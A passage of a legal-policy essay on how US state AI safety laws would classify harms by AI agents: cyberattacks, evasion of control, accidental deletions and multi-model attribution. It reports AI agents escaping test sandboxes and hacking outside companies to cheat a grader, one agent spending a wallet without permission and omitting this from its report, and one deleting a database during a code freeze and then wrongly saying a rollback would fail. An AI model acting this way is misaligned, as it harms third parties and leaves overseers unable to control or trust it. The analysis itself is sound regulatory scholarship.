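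| Merriam-Webster | Only if it was trying to do harm | No, because its access was legal |
| New York's rules for financial companies | Yes | Yes |

A break-in should probably count as a cyberattack even when the intruder only wants information, because people commonly call it one. Wiping a bank's records should probably count too, because it is an attack on the bank's computer system no matter who supplied the password.

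Adopting either criminal statute whole would be a mistake, though, because both require knowledge or intent, which would bring back the mental-state questions that this route seems to avoid. A court could instead take only the conduct element from computer-crime law. It would still need some notion of aim, because an agent that crashes a hospital's website by requesting the same page too often has disrupted it without permission, but few people would call that an attack.

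The term "cyberattack" also has to exclude harms in which a computer is only the tool. The utility's agent that cut off twelve care homes sent ordinary commands through a control system the utility had told it to use. If that counted as a cyberattack, so would nearly every harm an agent causes, because software always acts through computers.

### SB 1047's separate clause

The cyberattack clause in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final version of SB 1047, covered only attacks on critical infrastructure. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. Within that limit, the clause applied regardless of human oversight, to a series of attacks as well as a single one, and whether the model carried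 out the attack or gave a human "precise instructions" for it.

SB 53 covers an attack on any target, so an attack on a toy company's servers could count if the losses were large enough. But it no longer covers a criminal who blacks out a city by following a model's instructions, because the model didn't conduct the attack. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would restore part of that coverage. Its July version adds cyber weapons to the item on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so help from a model could be enough.

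SB 1047 could limit its cyberattack clause to infrastructure because its crime clause covered much other hacking. The crime clause did so because Section 502 is in the Penal Code and its offenses generally require knowledge. Legislators later cut the list to four crimes, none of them a computer crime, so the undefined word "cyberattack" had to cover all of that hacking as well.

### What it takes to evade control

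Suppose an agent is operating the cranes at a port when its connection to the control room fails. It keeps moving containers according to its last instructions and kills several workers before anyone can cut the power. The operators have lost control of the agent, but "evading" is an odd word for what it did. The word would fit if the agent had been told to stop and had moved its work to another machine to keep going.

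The wording of the laws supports this distinction. Their lists of reportable incidents refer to "loss of control", which can happen without the model acting to escape control. Courts usually assume that a legislature that chose different words meant different things. Illinois's act also requires developers to plan for a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which again suggests getting around a control.

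The argument for including a runaway process is that people die either way, and a law about catastrophes shouldn't depend on why nobody could stop the machine. That would be a good reason to write "escaping human control, for any reason" into the definition, but "evading" is hard to read that broadly.

A model's conduct should count as evasion if the model registered a restriction and acted to get past it, even if evasion wasn't its ultimate goal. This requires some evidence of what the model knew, but much less than murder does. Logs often record whether a stop command arrived and what the agent did next.

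It is harder to say how much disobedience amounts to evasion. A user may trick a model into ignoring its developer's rules, so that it obeys the user but defeats one of the developer's restrictions. If every broken rule counted as evasion, most misuse would qualify, and the separate items on weapons and unsupervised crimes would add little. "Evasion of control" is a more useful category if it covers only models that escape the control of people who could otherwise stop or confine them. An agent that disconnects a customer against instructions has broken a rule but has not evaded control in this sense, because its operator can still switch it off.

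A harm can count through this route even if an engineer watched the whole time and couldn't stop it. If a model escapes a test environment and then crashes a hospital's computers by mistake, the harm could also count, because it arises from an incident that includes the evasion.

### Break-ins by models in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an event in which both routes would have been available. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and then the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. KQED pointed out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company.

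Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that around 1,200 agents found an unauthorized message board that the models were using, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed they needed more to satisfy the grader. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and some others refused to take part.

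The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI reported no injuries and no effect on its own customers' data. It quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused some training and extended its monitoring.

If the damage had exceeded $1 billion, the intrusion would have counted as an unsupervised cyberattack under any sensible definition, except perhaps Merriam-Webster's, which requires an intent to cause harm, because the models were trying to get answers. OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", and it wasn't running its monitors of the models' reasoning during the test. The models also evaded OpenAI's control by getting around the test's isolation.

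Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another incident, which OpenAI described a day before acknowledging its part in the Hugging Face breach. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, or isolated test environment, and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. That looks like evasion without a cyberattack on anyone else. If such a post had led to a catastrophe, the evasion route could have applied even though posting to a website is normally harmless and legal.

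Anthropic's incidents, in which its models attacked real companies during security exercises, more likely involve a cyberattack without evasion of control. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained a company's credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software, and it took credentials from a security company and used them to enter more of that company's systems. In the third, the model stopped when it recognized that the company was real, but it had already broken into one of the company's applications. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case of unauthorized access that September.

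Anthropic had told the models in the first three incidents that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. Because nothing blocked their access, the models could hardly have evaded control, so a harm above the thresholds would have counted only if it qualified as a cyberattack or one of the four crimes.

These incidents also raise the question of whether a cyberattack requires a guilty mind. A human who honestly believed that every target was part of an exercise would have a strong defense to a charge of unauthorized access. But if the same intrusion had shut down a hospital and killed 60 people, most people would still say that the hospital had suffered a cyberattack. The model's false belief would explain the attack, but nothing in the statute justifies ignoring the deaths because of that belief, and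 applying the human-substitution test here could exclude them.

In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover and disclose them. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that models OpenAI had asked to look up public data broke into live systems and took non-public records. Those intrusions fit the cyberattack route if nobody was supervising the models. In September, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) had already reported that outside researchers found undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico.

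In another of the October disclosures, a model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to test it. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the model spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. They were test-network tokens with little real value. Kovacs adds that the model left the spending out of its report. If the wallet had held more than $1 billion, theft would be the most natural description. Whether it would also be a cyberattack would depend on whether using someone else's wallet counts as breaking into a computer system.

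### Loss of control without an injury

These events were worth reporting whether or not they reached the catastrophe thresholds, but the state laws make reporting depend heavily on harm. In California, New York and Illinois, a loss of control is reportable by itself only if it causes "death or bodily injury". A loss of control that breaks one person's arm therefore qualifies, while one in which a model escapes and destroys $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone does not.

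The FRONTIER Act's July version lists "Loss of control of such model" without requiring an injury, so it would have covered the Hugging Face incident even if the models had taken nothing. SB 1047 was also broader than the current state laws in this respect. It would have required reports of some autonomous behavior that no user requested, and of the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), if either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

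California's law was already in force when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach would have triggered the three states' reporting rules.

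Snow's answer is right for the loss-of-control category, since nobody was hurt, but it is less certain for another category that requires no injury. That category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to elicit such behavior, but OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking inside a sandbox, not escapes from it. The models clearly subverted controls, so any dispute would mostly be over whether they had deceived OpenAI or only defeated its software.

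Removing the injury condition would avoid that dispute and give officials earlier warning. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects unauthorized access to become more frequent and more consequential, and argues that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. However, the FRONTIER Act's wording doesn't define loss of control either, so a developer might have to report every agent that ran for two minutes after someone pressed stop. Limiting the category to models that leave their authorized environment or resist a shutdown would exclude most trivial cases without requiring an injury.

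### Whether computer harms still need the crime test

The crime analogy is largely unnecessary for break-ins. Investigators could classify the Hugging Face intrusion without deciding whether copying data is theft or whether the agents intended to steal anything. They also wouldn't need the analogy to classify an attack in which a model entered a power grid's control system without permission and disabled the grid. The four crimes might not cover such an attack if it damaged only property.

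The test still matters when an agent uses access that someone gave it. The bank's agent can use a valid password to move customers' deposits to accounts it controls. An agent can also send a threat from its own email account or give investors false figures. None of these harms requires an attack on a computer, and the agent's operator may be able to switch it off throughout. They could fall outside the definition if theft and extortion were not on the list.

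Defining "cyberattack" as any harmful misuse of a computer would leave the four crimes with little to add when the actor is software. Companies are also giving agents more permissions so they can do more work. An agent that already has access to a payment system doesn't need to break in, so whether its transfer counts may depend entirely on whether it was theft.

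## Whether accidental destruction by an AI agent counts

Agents with wide permissions also destroy things by accident. Since 2025 they have deleted company databases, home folders and tens of thousands of files, mostly during routine tasks. These losses were far below the thresholds in the state laws, but an unsupervised agent could cause a much larger loss in the same way. Whether that loss would count depends on why the agent deleted the data, because a human who destroys property through an honest mistake has usually committed no crime.

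### What the agents destroyed

In July 2025 the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose software builds apps from plain-language descriptions. The agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing without approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. According to Replit documentation quoted by the news site The Stack, rollbacks would reverse database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data.

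The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. That explanation deserves little weight, since models have shown no special insight into their own motives. The freeze is better evidence because it came before the deletion.

In December 2025 Amazon's cloud business had an outage in Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), which relays that report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon blames user error, a misconfigured role that it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. It adds that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Both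 accounts could be true, because the misconfigured role would explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it did.

Similar reports became common in 2026. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds that April. Few supervisors could have stepped in that quickly.

In July a developer who was reworking a website connected Claude Opus 5 to the site's live database and let it run commands and fix problems. Opus 5 ran a command that needed a disposable database to rebuild from scratch, but gave it the live one. The command reset all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews. Backups and other sources preserved much of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild the site. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov,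 2026) describes the case from the developer's Reddit post.

In August another developer, Sebastien Guillemot, asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up temporary files left by agents. Fable started a second copy of itself to check that the script was safe. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched to an older model, Opus 4.8, which ran the safety test and deleted 700 GB of Guillemot's data, including a week's work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision", in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things. The same month, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reported that Opus 5 had deleted a user's home folder after mistaking it for a temporary backup.

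The most instructive case, from September, rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer told Claude Code to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten repair jobs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test area containing 614 folders that were really pointers to the original files. InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026) ("I broke something") explains that the agent didn't recognize the pointers and followed them while cleaning up. It deleted about 55,550 files, 48,218 of them originals. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, and also destroyed the stored history the developer would have needed to restore the files.

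An October case may not have involved an agent. Sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*, a reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the backup had failed, so the producers had to recut the season from the surviving raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports TV4's denial, and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treats the AI claim as disputed.

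### Four kinds of accident

Opus 5 mistakenly treated a live database as disposable, and Claude Code mistook pointers to the originals for ordinary folders in a test area. A human who made either mistake would not have intended the loss or known it would happen. They might still have been negligent, even grossly so, because a competent engineer checks what a command will delete before running it. If they had noticed that the data might be live and carried on, their conduct would be closer to recklessness.

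An agent may delete files because it misread an instruction. In the forum post *Cursor deleted files across my entire system*, a user says they asked an agent to remove obsolete files that weren't related to the current project. The agent deleted personal documents, videos and other programs, most of which were unrelated to the project. A contributor to the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* blames the loss of one small folder on a prompt to clean up "junk". Nobody has verified either story. A human who misread such a request would have deleted the files on purpose, believing the owner wanted them gone. Their fault would be carelessness, because they didn't ask first.

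The Replit deletion looks like a case of an agent ignoring an explicit prohibition. An employee who remembers an order not to touch a database and deletes it anyway knows they have no permission, even if they expect no lasting damage. But an agent can lose track of an early instruction during a long session, which is more like forgetting. Investigators could check whether the instruction was still in the text the model was processing when it acted.

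In the September case, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, but it apparently didn't know that it was touching the originals, so the case belongs with the accidents caused by mistaken beliefs. Classifying accidents only by whether the user had forbidden the action would put it in the wrong group.

None of these deletions is clearly a case in which the agent noted a harmful side effect and accepted it. The closest real example is Claude Mythos 5's upload of malicious software. In reruns, the model went ahead with the upload even when it had written that its target might be real. A human who did this would be acting recklessly, or knowingly if the harm was nearly certain.

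### A $1.3 billion loss

Suppose a logistics company tells an agent to free up storage space across its network and leaves it running overnight. The agent deletes the records that 40 refrigerated warehouses use to set their temperatures, along with the backups. The cooling shuts down, and by morning $1.1 billion of customers' food and medicine has spoiled. The deleted records were worth another $200 million. Nobody is injured. The agent runs on a frontier model, which clearly contributed to the loss.

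The agent might have had any of these reasons:

- It mistook the live records for leftovers from an old test system.
- The company had told it to delete "finished" shipments, and it included goods that had arrived but were still in storage.
- The company had forbidden all deletions that night. The agent registered the order but went ahead to meet its storage target, without realizing that the cooling depended on the records.
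- It had permission to delete records, worked out that the cooling might fail, and deleted them anyway.

The loss is well over the $500 million that SB 1047 as passed requires, and an agent that nobody is watching has "limited" human oversight. The agent's conduct must also fit an existing Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. California punishes people who recklessly cause a fire, but it has no general crime of destroying property through carelessness, however extreme. The cases of the mistaken belief and the misread instruction therefore probably fall outside the crime clause.

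Deleting data despite a prohibition probably counts, because Section 502 of the Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer system and delete data without permission. If "knowingly" applied only to the access, honest mistakes could count too, but then many careless technicians would be criminals. It is harder to decide whether destruction counts when the agent accepted it as a side effect. The nearest crime is vandalism, which requires malice, and a court would have to decide whether taking risks with other people's property is malicious.

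The catch-all in the California Legislature's final text didn't require a crime, so the loss of a large stock of medicine might qualify regardless of why the agent caused it. But a court could equally decide that the catch-all shouldn't cover accidents that the crime clause excludes.

The loss exceeds the original RAISE Act's $1 billion threshold, and no human intervened. New York treats reckless damage more strictly than California does. Under Section 145.00 of its Penal Law, a person commits a crime by recklessly causing more than $250 in damage to someone else's property without a right to do so or reasonable grounds to believe they have one. Damage that the agent accepted as a side effect would therefore probably count, though the offense is normally a minor one.

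Ignoring the prohibition probably counts as well, since the agent deliberately destroyed records it knew it had no right to destroy. A developer could argue that computer files aren't "property" for this crime, or that New York's separate computer offenses don't cover someone with valid access. New York has no general crime of damaging property through gross negligence, so the mistaken belief and the misread instruction don't count unless the agent recognized that it might be wrong. The act had no catch-all provision that would otherwise cover them.

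The loss is large enough for SB 53, and the agent had no meaningful human oversight. But as with the fuel depot fire, the agent took nothing, so none of the four crimes fits, whatever its reason for acting. The harm could count only as a cyberattack or an evasion of control.

An honest mistake is not an attack. Ignoring the prohibition might be one if a court counts any deletion the agent knows is unauthorized, but not if the court requires a hostile aim. The accepted side effect is less likely to count, because the agent was allowed to delete records. Neither would be evasion unless the agent also got around a lock or other control. The same uncertainties apply under New York's amended act and Illinois's SB 315.

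| Reason for the deletion | SB 1047 as passed | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Contested: only through the catch-all | No, unless the agent recognized that it might be wrong | No |
| Misread instruction | Contested: only through the catch-all | No, unless the agent recognized that it might be wrong | No |
| Ignored prohibition | Probably, as a computer crime | Probably, if files are property | Contested: only as a cyberattack |
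| Accepted side effect | Contested: depends on the meaning of malice | Probably, as reckless damage | Probably not |

The older wordings would therefore have covered fewer accidents than their references to recklessness and gross negligence suggest. They would mainly have added cases where the agent knew it was breaking a rule or taking a risk.

### Sixty deaths

Now suppose that the spoiled goods are worth little but include medicine that hospitals need urgently, and 60 patients die before replacements arrive.

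Gross negligence matters much more here because both California and New York punish some careless killings. Under SB 1047, a grossly careless mistake could count as involuntary manslaughter. The bill required "mass casualties" without defining the term, but few people would say 60 deaths were too few. None of the versions would count under the original RAISE Act, which required at least 100 people to die or suffer serious injury. Serious injuries to another 40 patients would meet that threshold. The nearest crime for a careless agent would then be criminally negligent homicide, which a court would probably accept as a crime of gross negligence.

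SB 53's threshold is lower, at more than 50 people, but the crimes it covers are narrower. The deaths could count as murder if the agent realized that it was endangering patients' lives and consciously disregarded this, but not if it made a mistake, misread its instructions or broke the rule without realizing that lives were at stake. They would not count as assault, since the agent applied no force to anyone. They might still be reportable as a loss of control.

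An agent that knowingly risks patients' lives can therefore meet SB 53's crime test, but one that knowingly risks a billion dollars of other people's property cannot. This is odd because SB 53 counts both kinds of harm as catastrophic, though most people would agree that lives matter more.

### Is the gap a flaw?

Victims are just as badly off when the harm is accidental, which is the simplest objection to leaving accidents out. A patient's family, for example, loses as much whether the agent misunderstood a label or understood it. But counting the harm wouldn't make victims better off, because SB 53 pays them nothing.

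Prevention is a stronger reason to include accidents. Most of the deletions since 2025 look like mistakes or misreadings, so a definition of catastrophe that excludes them may miss the most common way agents destroy property. A developer could comply with SB 53 without ever assessing the risk that its model will wipe the wrong system. After a disaster, the developer would have a reason to describe an ignored order as a misunderstanding, and officials might never receive the report they would need to check that claim.

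Defenders of the gap can reply that ordinary law already covers accidents. The owners of the spoiled food could sue the logistics company for negligence or breach of contract without proving that anyone meant to harm them. They might also sue the model's developer over a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over Character Technologies' chatbot app to proceed, although courts haven't settled when software counts as a product.

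These lawsuits may not recover the full loss, because contracts often cap damages and a logistics company may not have $1.3 billion. They also come after the loss, and they don't require a developer to plan for a disaster or report one to the state. Ordinary law therefore addresses the complaint about compensation well, but does little about the complaint about prevention.

The other defense is that a catastrophe law should stay narrow, because otherwise a warehouse fire that began with an agent's scheduling error could count as an AI catastrophe if it were costly enough. Few accidents would probably be that costly, though. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that this cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, but much of that was lost business rather than property damage, so even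 one of the most expensive software accidents ever might not have reached SB 53's property threshold.

A narrow scope is easier to defend for planning than for reporting, because a developer can't list every expensive mistake that a general-purpose model might make. Many of the remedies for real accidents are also outside the developer's control, and the companies and people who use models are usually best placed to apply them. After Lemkin lost his data, Replit separated its test databases from its live ones. Amazon began requiring a second person's review for access to live systems. Antipov advises giving agents read-only access by default and requiring confirmation before they delete anything.

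That reasoning applies mainly to mistaken beliefs and ambiguous instructions. If a model registers an order and disobeys it, or recognizes a danger and carries on, the developer is better able to find the problem and train it out. A reasonable compromise would exclude honest mistakes from the definition but include serious property damage that the agent knew was unauthorized or consciously risked. Adding vandalism to the list would cover only some of these cases, so the legislature would also have to name reckless damage.

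### The European Union's test of outcomes

The EU's AI Act avoids most of these distinctions. Article 3 defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
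- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition doesn't mention crime, mental state or human oversight, so the spoiled food would be serious harm to property whatever led the agent to delete the records. It also sets no minimum number of victims or dollar amount, so a single death could be enough. Investigators would still have to show that the AI system led to the harm, which could be difficult in a case like the Swedish one, but they wouldn't have to prove knowledge or intent.

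The EU's definition can be this broad because it mainly identifies events for companies to report, whereas the definition in California's SB 53 also governs planning. The EU's reporting duties also fall mainly on providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk and on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, rather than on everyone whose AI system causes harm.

Officials can't identify the most worrying incidents from outcomes alone. If a model deletes a warehouse's records because of a bad label, the fix may be a better label, but a model that understood the danger and carried on may need to be taken out of service. Officials can ask about the cause after they receive a report, though. California could borrow the EU's approach for reporting alone, by requiring a report whenever an unsupervised frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,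 or $1 billion of property damage. That would cover the logistics disaster without requiring developers to plan for every possible mistake.

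## Attributing the conduct to one model among several

Even a reporting rule based only on outcomes would require someone to work out which model contributed to the harm. The current laws require more. SB 53 covers deaths and losses from a single incident in which "a frontier model" does one of the listed things, and it has no term for a team of models or the product that connects them, so someone has to decide which model engaged in the conduct. That decision affects which company has to report and which model's information the imagined human should have. It can also take the harm outside the law if the model is too small to be a frontier model.

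SB 53 refers to "a" frontier model, but its definitions are in California's Business and Professions Code, which has a general rule that the singular includes the plural. Two frontier models that break into a hospital's network together can therefore probably count as carrying out a cyberattack. The rule helps less with the four crimes, because two people who each do part of what would be a murder are not guilty of murder if neither has the state of mind it requires.

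### How companies combine models

In many agent systems, a planner divides a job among subordinate agents, which often run on smaller models because these are cheaper. If a subordinate running on a smaller model does the damage, the harm may count only if a court attributes it to the planner.

Some products contain a router, which chooses a model for each request. Anthropic's software made a similar switch, from Claude Fable to Opus 4.8, before the 700 GB deletion in August 2026. A log that recorded only the product's name would not have shown the switch. Agents from different companies also deal with each other, as when a retailer's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent. Each developer may have records of only its own model's side of the exchange.

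Companies also make new versions of a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training toward the new version's total, so a fine-tuned frontier model is still a frontier model. Companies can also distill a model by training a smaller one on its output, and the smaller model may fall below the computing threshold. The original RAISE Act expressly covered distilled models, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), but SB 53 doesn't mention them.

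Suppose a water company leaves three frontier models running its wells overnight. The analyst model reads laboratory results, the planner chooses which wells to use, and the controller opens and closes the valves. The developer Alder made the analyst and the planner, and its competitor Birch made the controller. A chemical spill poisons the east well. The analyst works out that the water could kill people, but its report to the planner gives only the average quality across all the wells. The planner picks the east well because pumping from it is cheapest. The controller opens the valve, and 60 people die.

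### Enabling a harm and contributing to it

SB 1047 covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model, and the original RAISE Act applied the same words to the developer's activity. SB 53 requires only that the developer's activity "materially contribute". "Enabling" a harm suggests making it possible, or at least much easier to cause, while a model can contribute to a harm just by giving an order.

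The change matters most in the exclusion for combined systems. The final text of SB 1047 excluded harms from a model combined with other software, "including other models", if the model hadn't materially contributed to "the other software's ability" to cause or enable the harm. Birch's controller could already open every valve, so Alder could have argued that the exclusion applied because its planner gave the controller an order but no new ability. That argument would have been much weaker if the planner had also supplied a password the controller lacked. SB 53's exclusion depends on whether the model materially contributed to the harm itself, and Alder's planner plainly did by ordering the controller to use the poisoned well.

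SB 53 also leaves out the words "including other models". This probably changes nothing, because a model is software in the ordinary sense and the exclusion is nearly redundant. The exclusion removes harms to which the model did not materially contribute, but the main definition already requires the developer's activity to contribute materially.

SB 53 doesn't define "materially". California injury law similarly requires that conduct be a "substantial factor" in the harm, which excludes remote or trivial causes. By that standard, the planner and the controller both contributed materially. The analyst probably did too, if its job included warning about unsafe water.

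The definition also uses the phrase "a frontier model" twice, and the two phrases need not refer to the same model. On a literal reading, Alder's work on its planner could count as materially contributing to deaths from an incident in which Birch's controller carried out the listed conduct. It is more natural to read both phrases as referring to one model, but the literal reading fits the Illinois General Assembly's act, which requires developers to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of" their frontier models. Under that reading, Alder could not ignore a catastrophe just because a competitor's model had carried it out.

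Several models can contribute to the same deaths, so the causal wording will seldom exclude a system as a whole. It is harder to show that one of the models did something that would be a crime if a human had done it.

### When one model knows and another acts

A human planner who trusted the analyst's report would not be a murderer, nor would a human controller who followed the plan. A human analyst would have known about the poison, but perhaps not that anyone was about to use the well. The knowledge and the act could together amount to murder, but they are split between different models.

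Under the criminal law rule of innocent agency, someone who tricks a courier into delivering a bomb is as guilty as if they had delivered it themselves. If the analyst wanted the town to use the east well and lied that its water was clean, the analyst's own conduct could count as murder. It wouldn't matter that Birch's controller opened the valve, or whether the controller was a frontier model. The same rule would cover a planner that splits a crime into harmless-looking tasks so that no subordinate refuses, as the hackers who used Claude Code did in 2025.

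Silence is harder to judge. A human who tests drinking water for a living would probably have a legal duty to warn, so the deaths could count if the analyst realized that the planner might choose the east well and the analyst knowingly left out the warning. They wouldn't count if the analyst assumed that someone had already closed the well.

In aiding and abetting, unlike innocent agency, both participants are guilty. The helper must know what the other person intends and must mean to help. An example would be a controller that had decided to poison the town and an analyst that knew this and sent it the valve codes to help. SB 1047 named aiding and abetting and SB 53 doesn't, but the omission probably matters little for murder.

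The human-substitution test is hard to apply to aiding and abetting. If the investigator imagines only the analyst as a human, there is no human murderer for the analyst to help. The investigator would also have to imagine the controller as a human, or treat it as a tool that the analyst used. Either approach seems reasonable, because without one of them a model could escape the test by having an AI accomplice instead of a human one.

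### Adding up what several models know

These rules don't help when no model has a guilty mind and the danger is apparent only from the models' combined information. Courts have faced a similar problem with large companies. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. James McDonough repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing one teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank didn't report the withdrawals. McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts.

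The trial judge had told jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved this instruction. However, Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, point out that the court found the bank's violation willful by looking at one head teller. That teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately didn't file a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

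Critics of this doctrine, known as collective knowledge, argue that it can turn a failure of communication into a crime. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* gives the example of an employee at a tax preparer who unknowingly files a false return while the colleague who knows about the error is out sick. *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* quotes a court's warning that treating a company as knowing everything its employees know "would likely paralyze a corporation".

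Courts have been even less willing to combine innocent pieces of knowledge into a guilty intent. Nyquist and colleagues describe a prosecution of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric in which the judge allowed an indictment based on the actions of all its employees. But the final instructions allowed jurors to find that the company had acted willfully only if a particular employee had. In 2025, Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual.

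The doctrine's best defense is that a company decides how to divide its work and shouldn't benefit from keeping its employees ignorant. That reasoning doesn't fit Alder and Birch well, because it was the water company that connected their models. Combining the models' knowledge also wouldn't make the deaths murder. If the analyst believed the well was closed, no model that knew about the poison consciously disregarded the danger.

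Collective knowledge could matter more for California's crime of assault, which requires knowing the facts but doesn't require recognizing the danger. Suppose that in the street festival example, one model had watched the trucks' cameras and another had chosen the route without learning about the crowd. The crash would be an assault if a court combined what the two models knew, but an accident if it considered each model separately.

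If the system that saw the crowd and the system that sent the trucks are copies of one model, it still makes more sense to judge each copy by its own information, unless another copy deliberately kept it ignorant. The case for combining their knowledge looks stronger here than for two different models, because SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training, and a literal reader could say that a single model both saw the crowd and sent the trucks. But copies don't automatically share what they read during a task, and the copy choosing the route knew no more about the crowd than a competitor's model would have.

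### Finding the model responsible

Before applying any of these rules, investigators have to find out which model made the important mistake or decision. Computer scientists call this failure attribution. The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains 184 records of AI teams failing at tasks. In each record, human experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

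*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the benchmark in which a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent correctly retrieved a table at step 12. Another overlooked *Demon Slayer* in the table at step 16, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The decisive mistake is the one at step 16, even though the wrong answer appeared later.

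In the original tests, language models read the records and tried to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. Their best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Newer methods do much better. Deng and colleagues first map which steps used information from earlier ones, then trace suspicious events back to their sources and forward to their effects. Using the model GLM-5.2, their method identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When cases and the exact step in 52.7%. On a selection of text cases from a newer benchmark, the figures were 85.4% and 80.3%.

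The newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark includes only errors that turned success into failure, so there is good evidence that the inserted error caused each failure.

However, inserted errors can leave clues that natural ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that, in two of the benchmark's systems, a simple word-based classifier identified the faulty step 95% to 100% of the time using each step's reasoning in isolation. On a different benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Large models that hadn't been trained on the benchmark's labels seemed not to depend on these clues, so the 80.3% isn't necessarily inflated. But the 52.7% is a safer guide to real incidents,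 because the failures in the original benchmark weren't inserted.

Experts also disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently label 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, only 16.2% were blamed by all three, and 56.1% were blamed by just one. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code.

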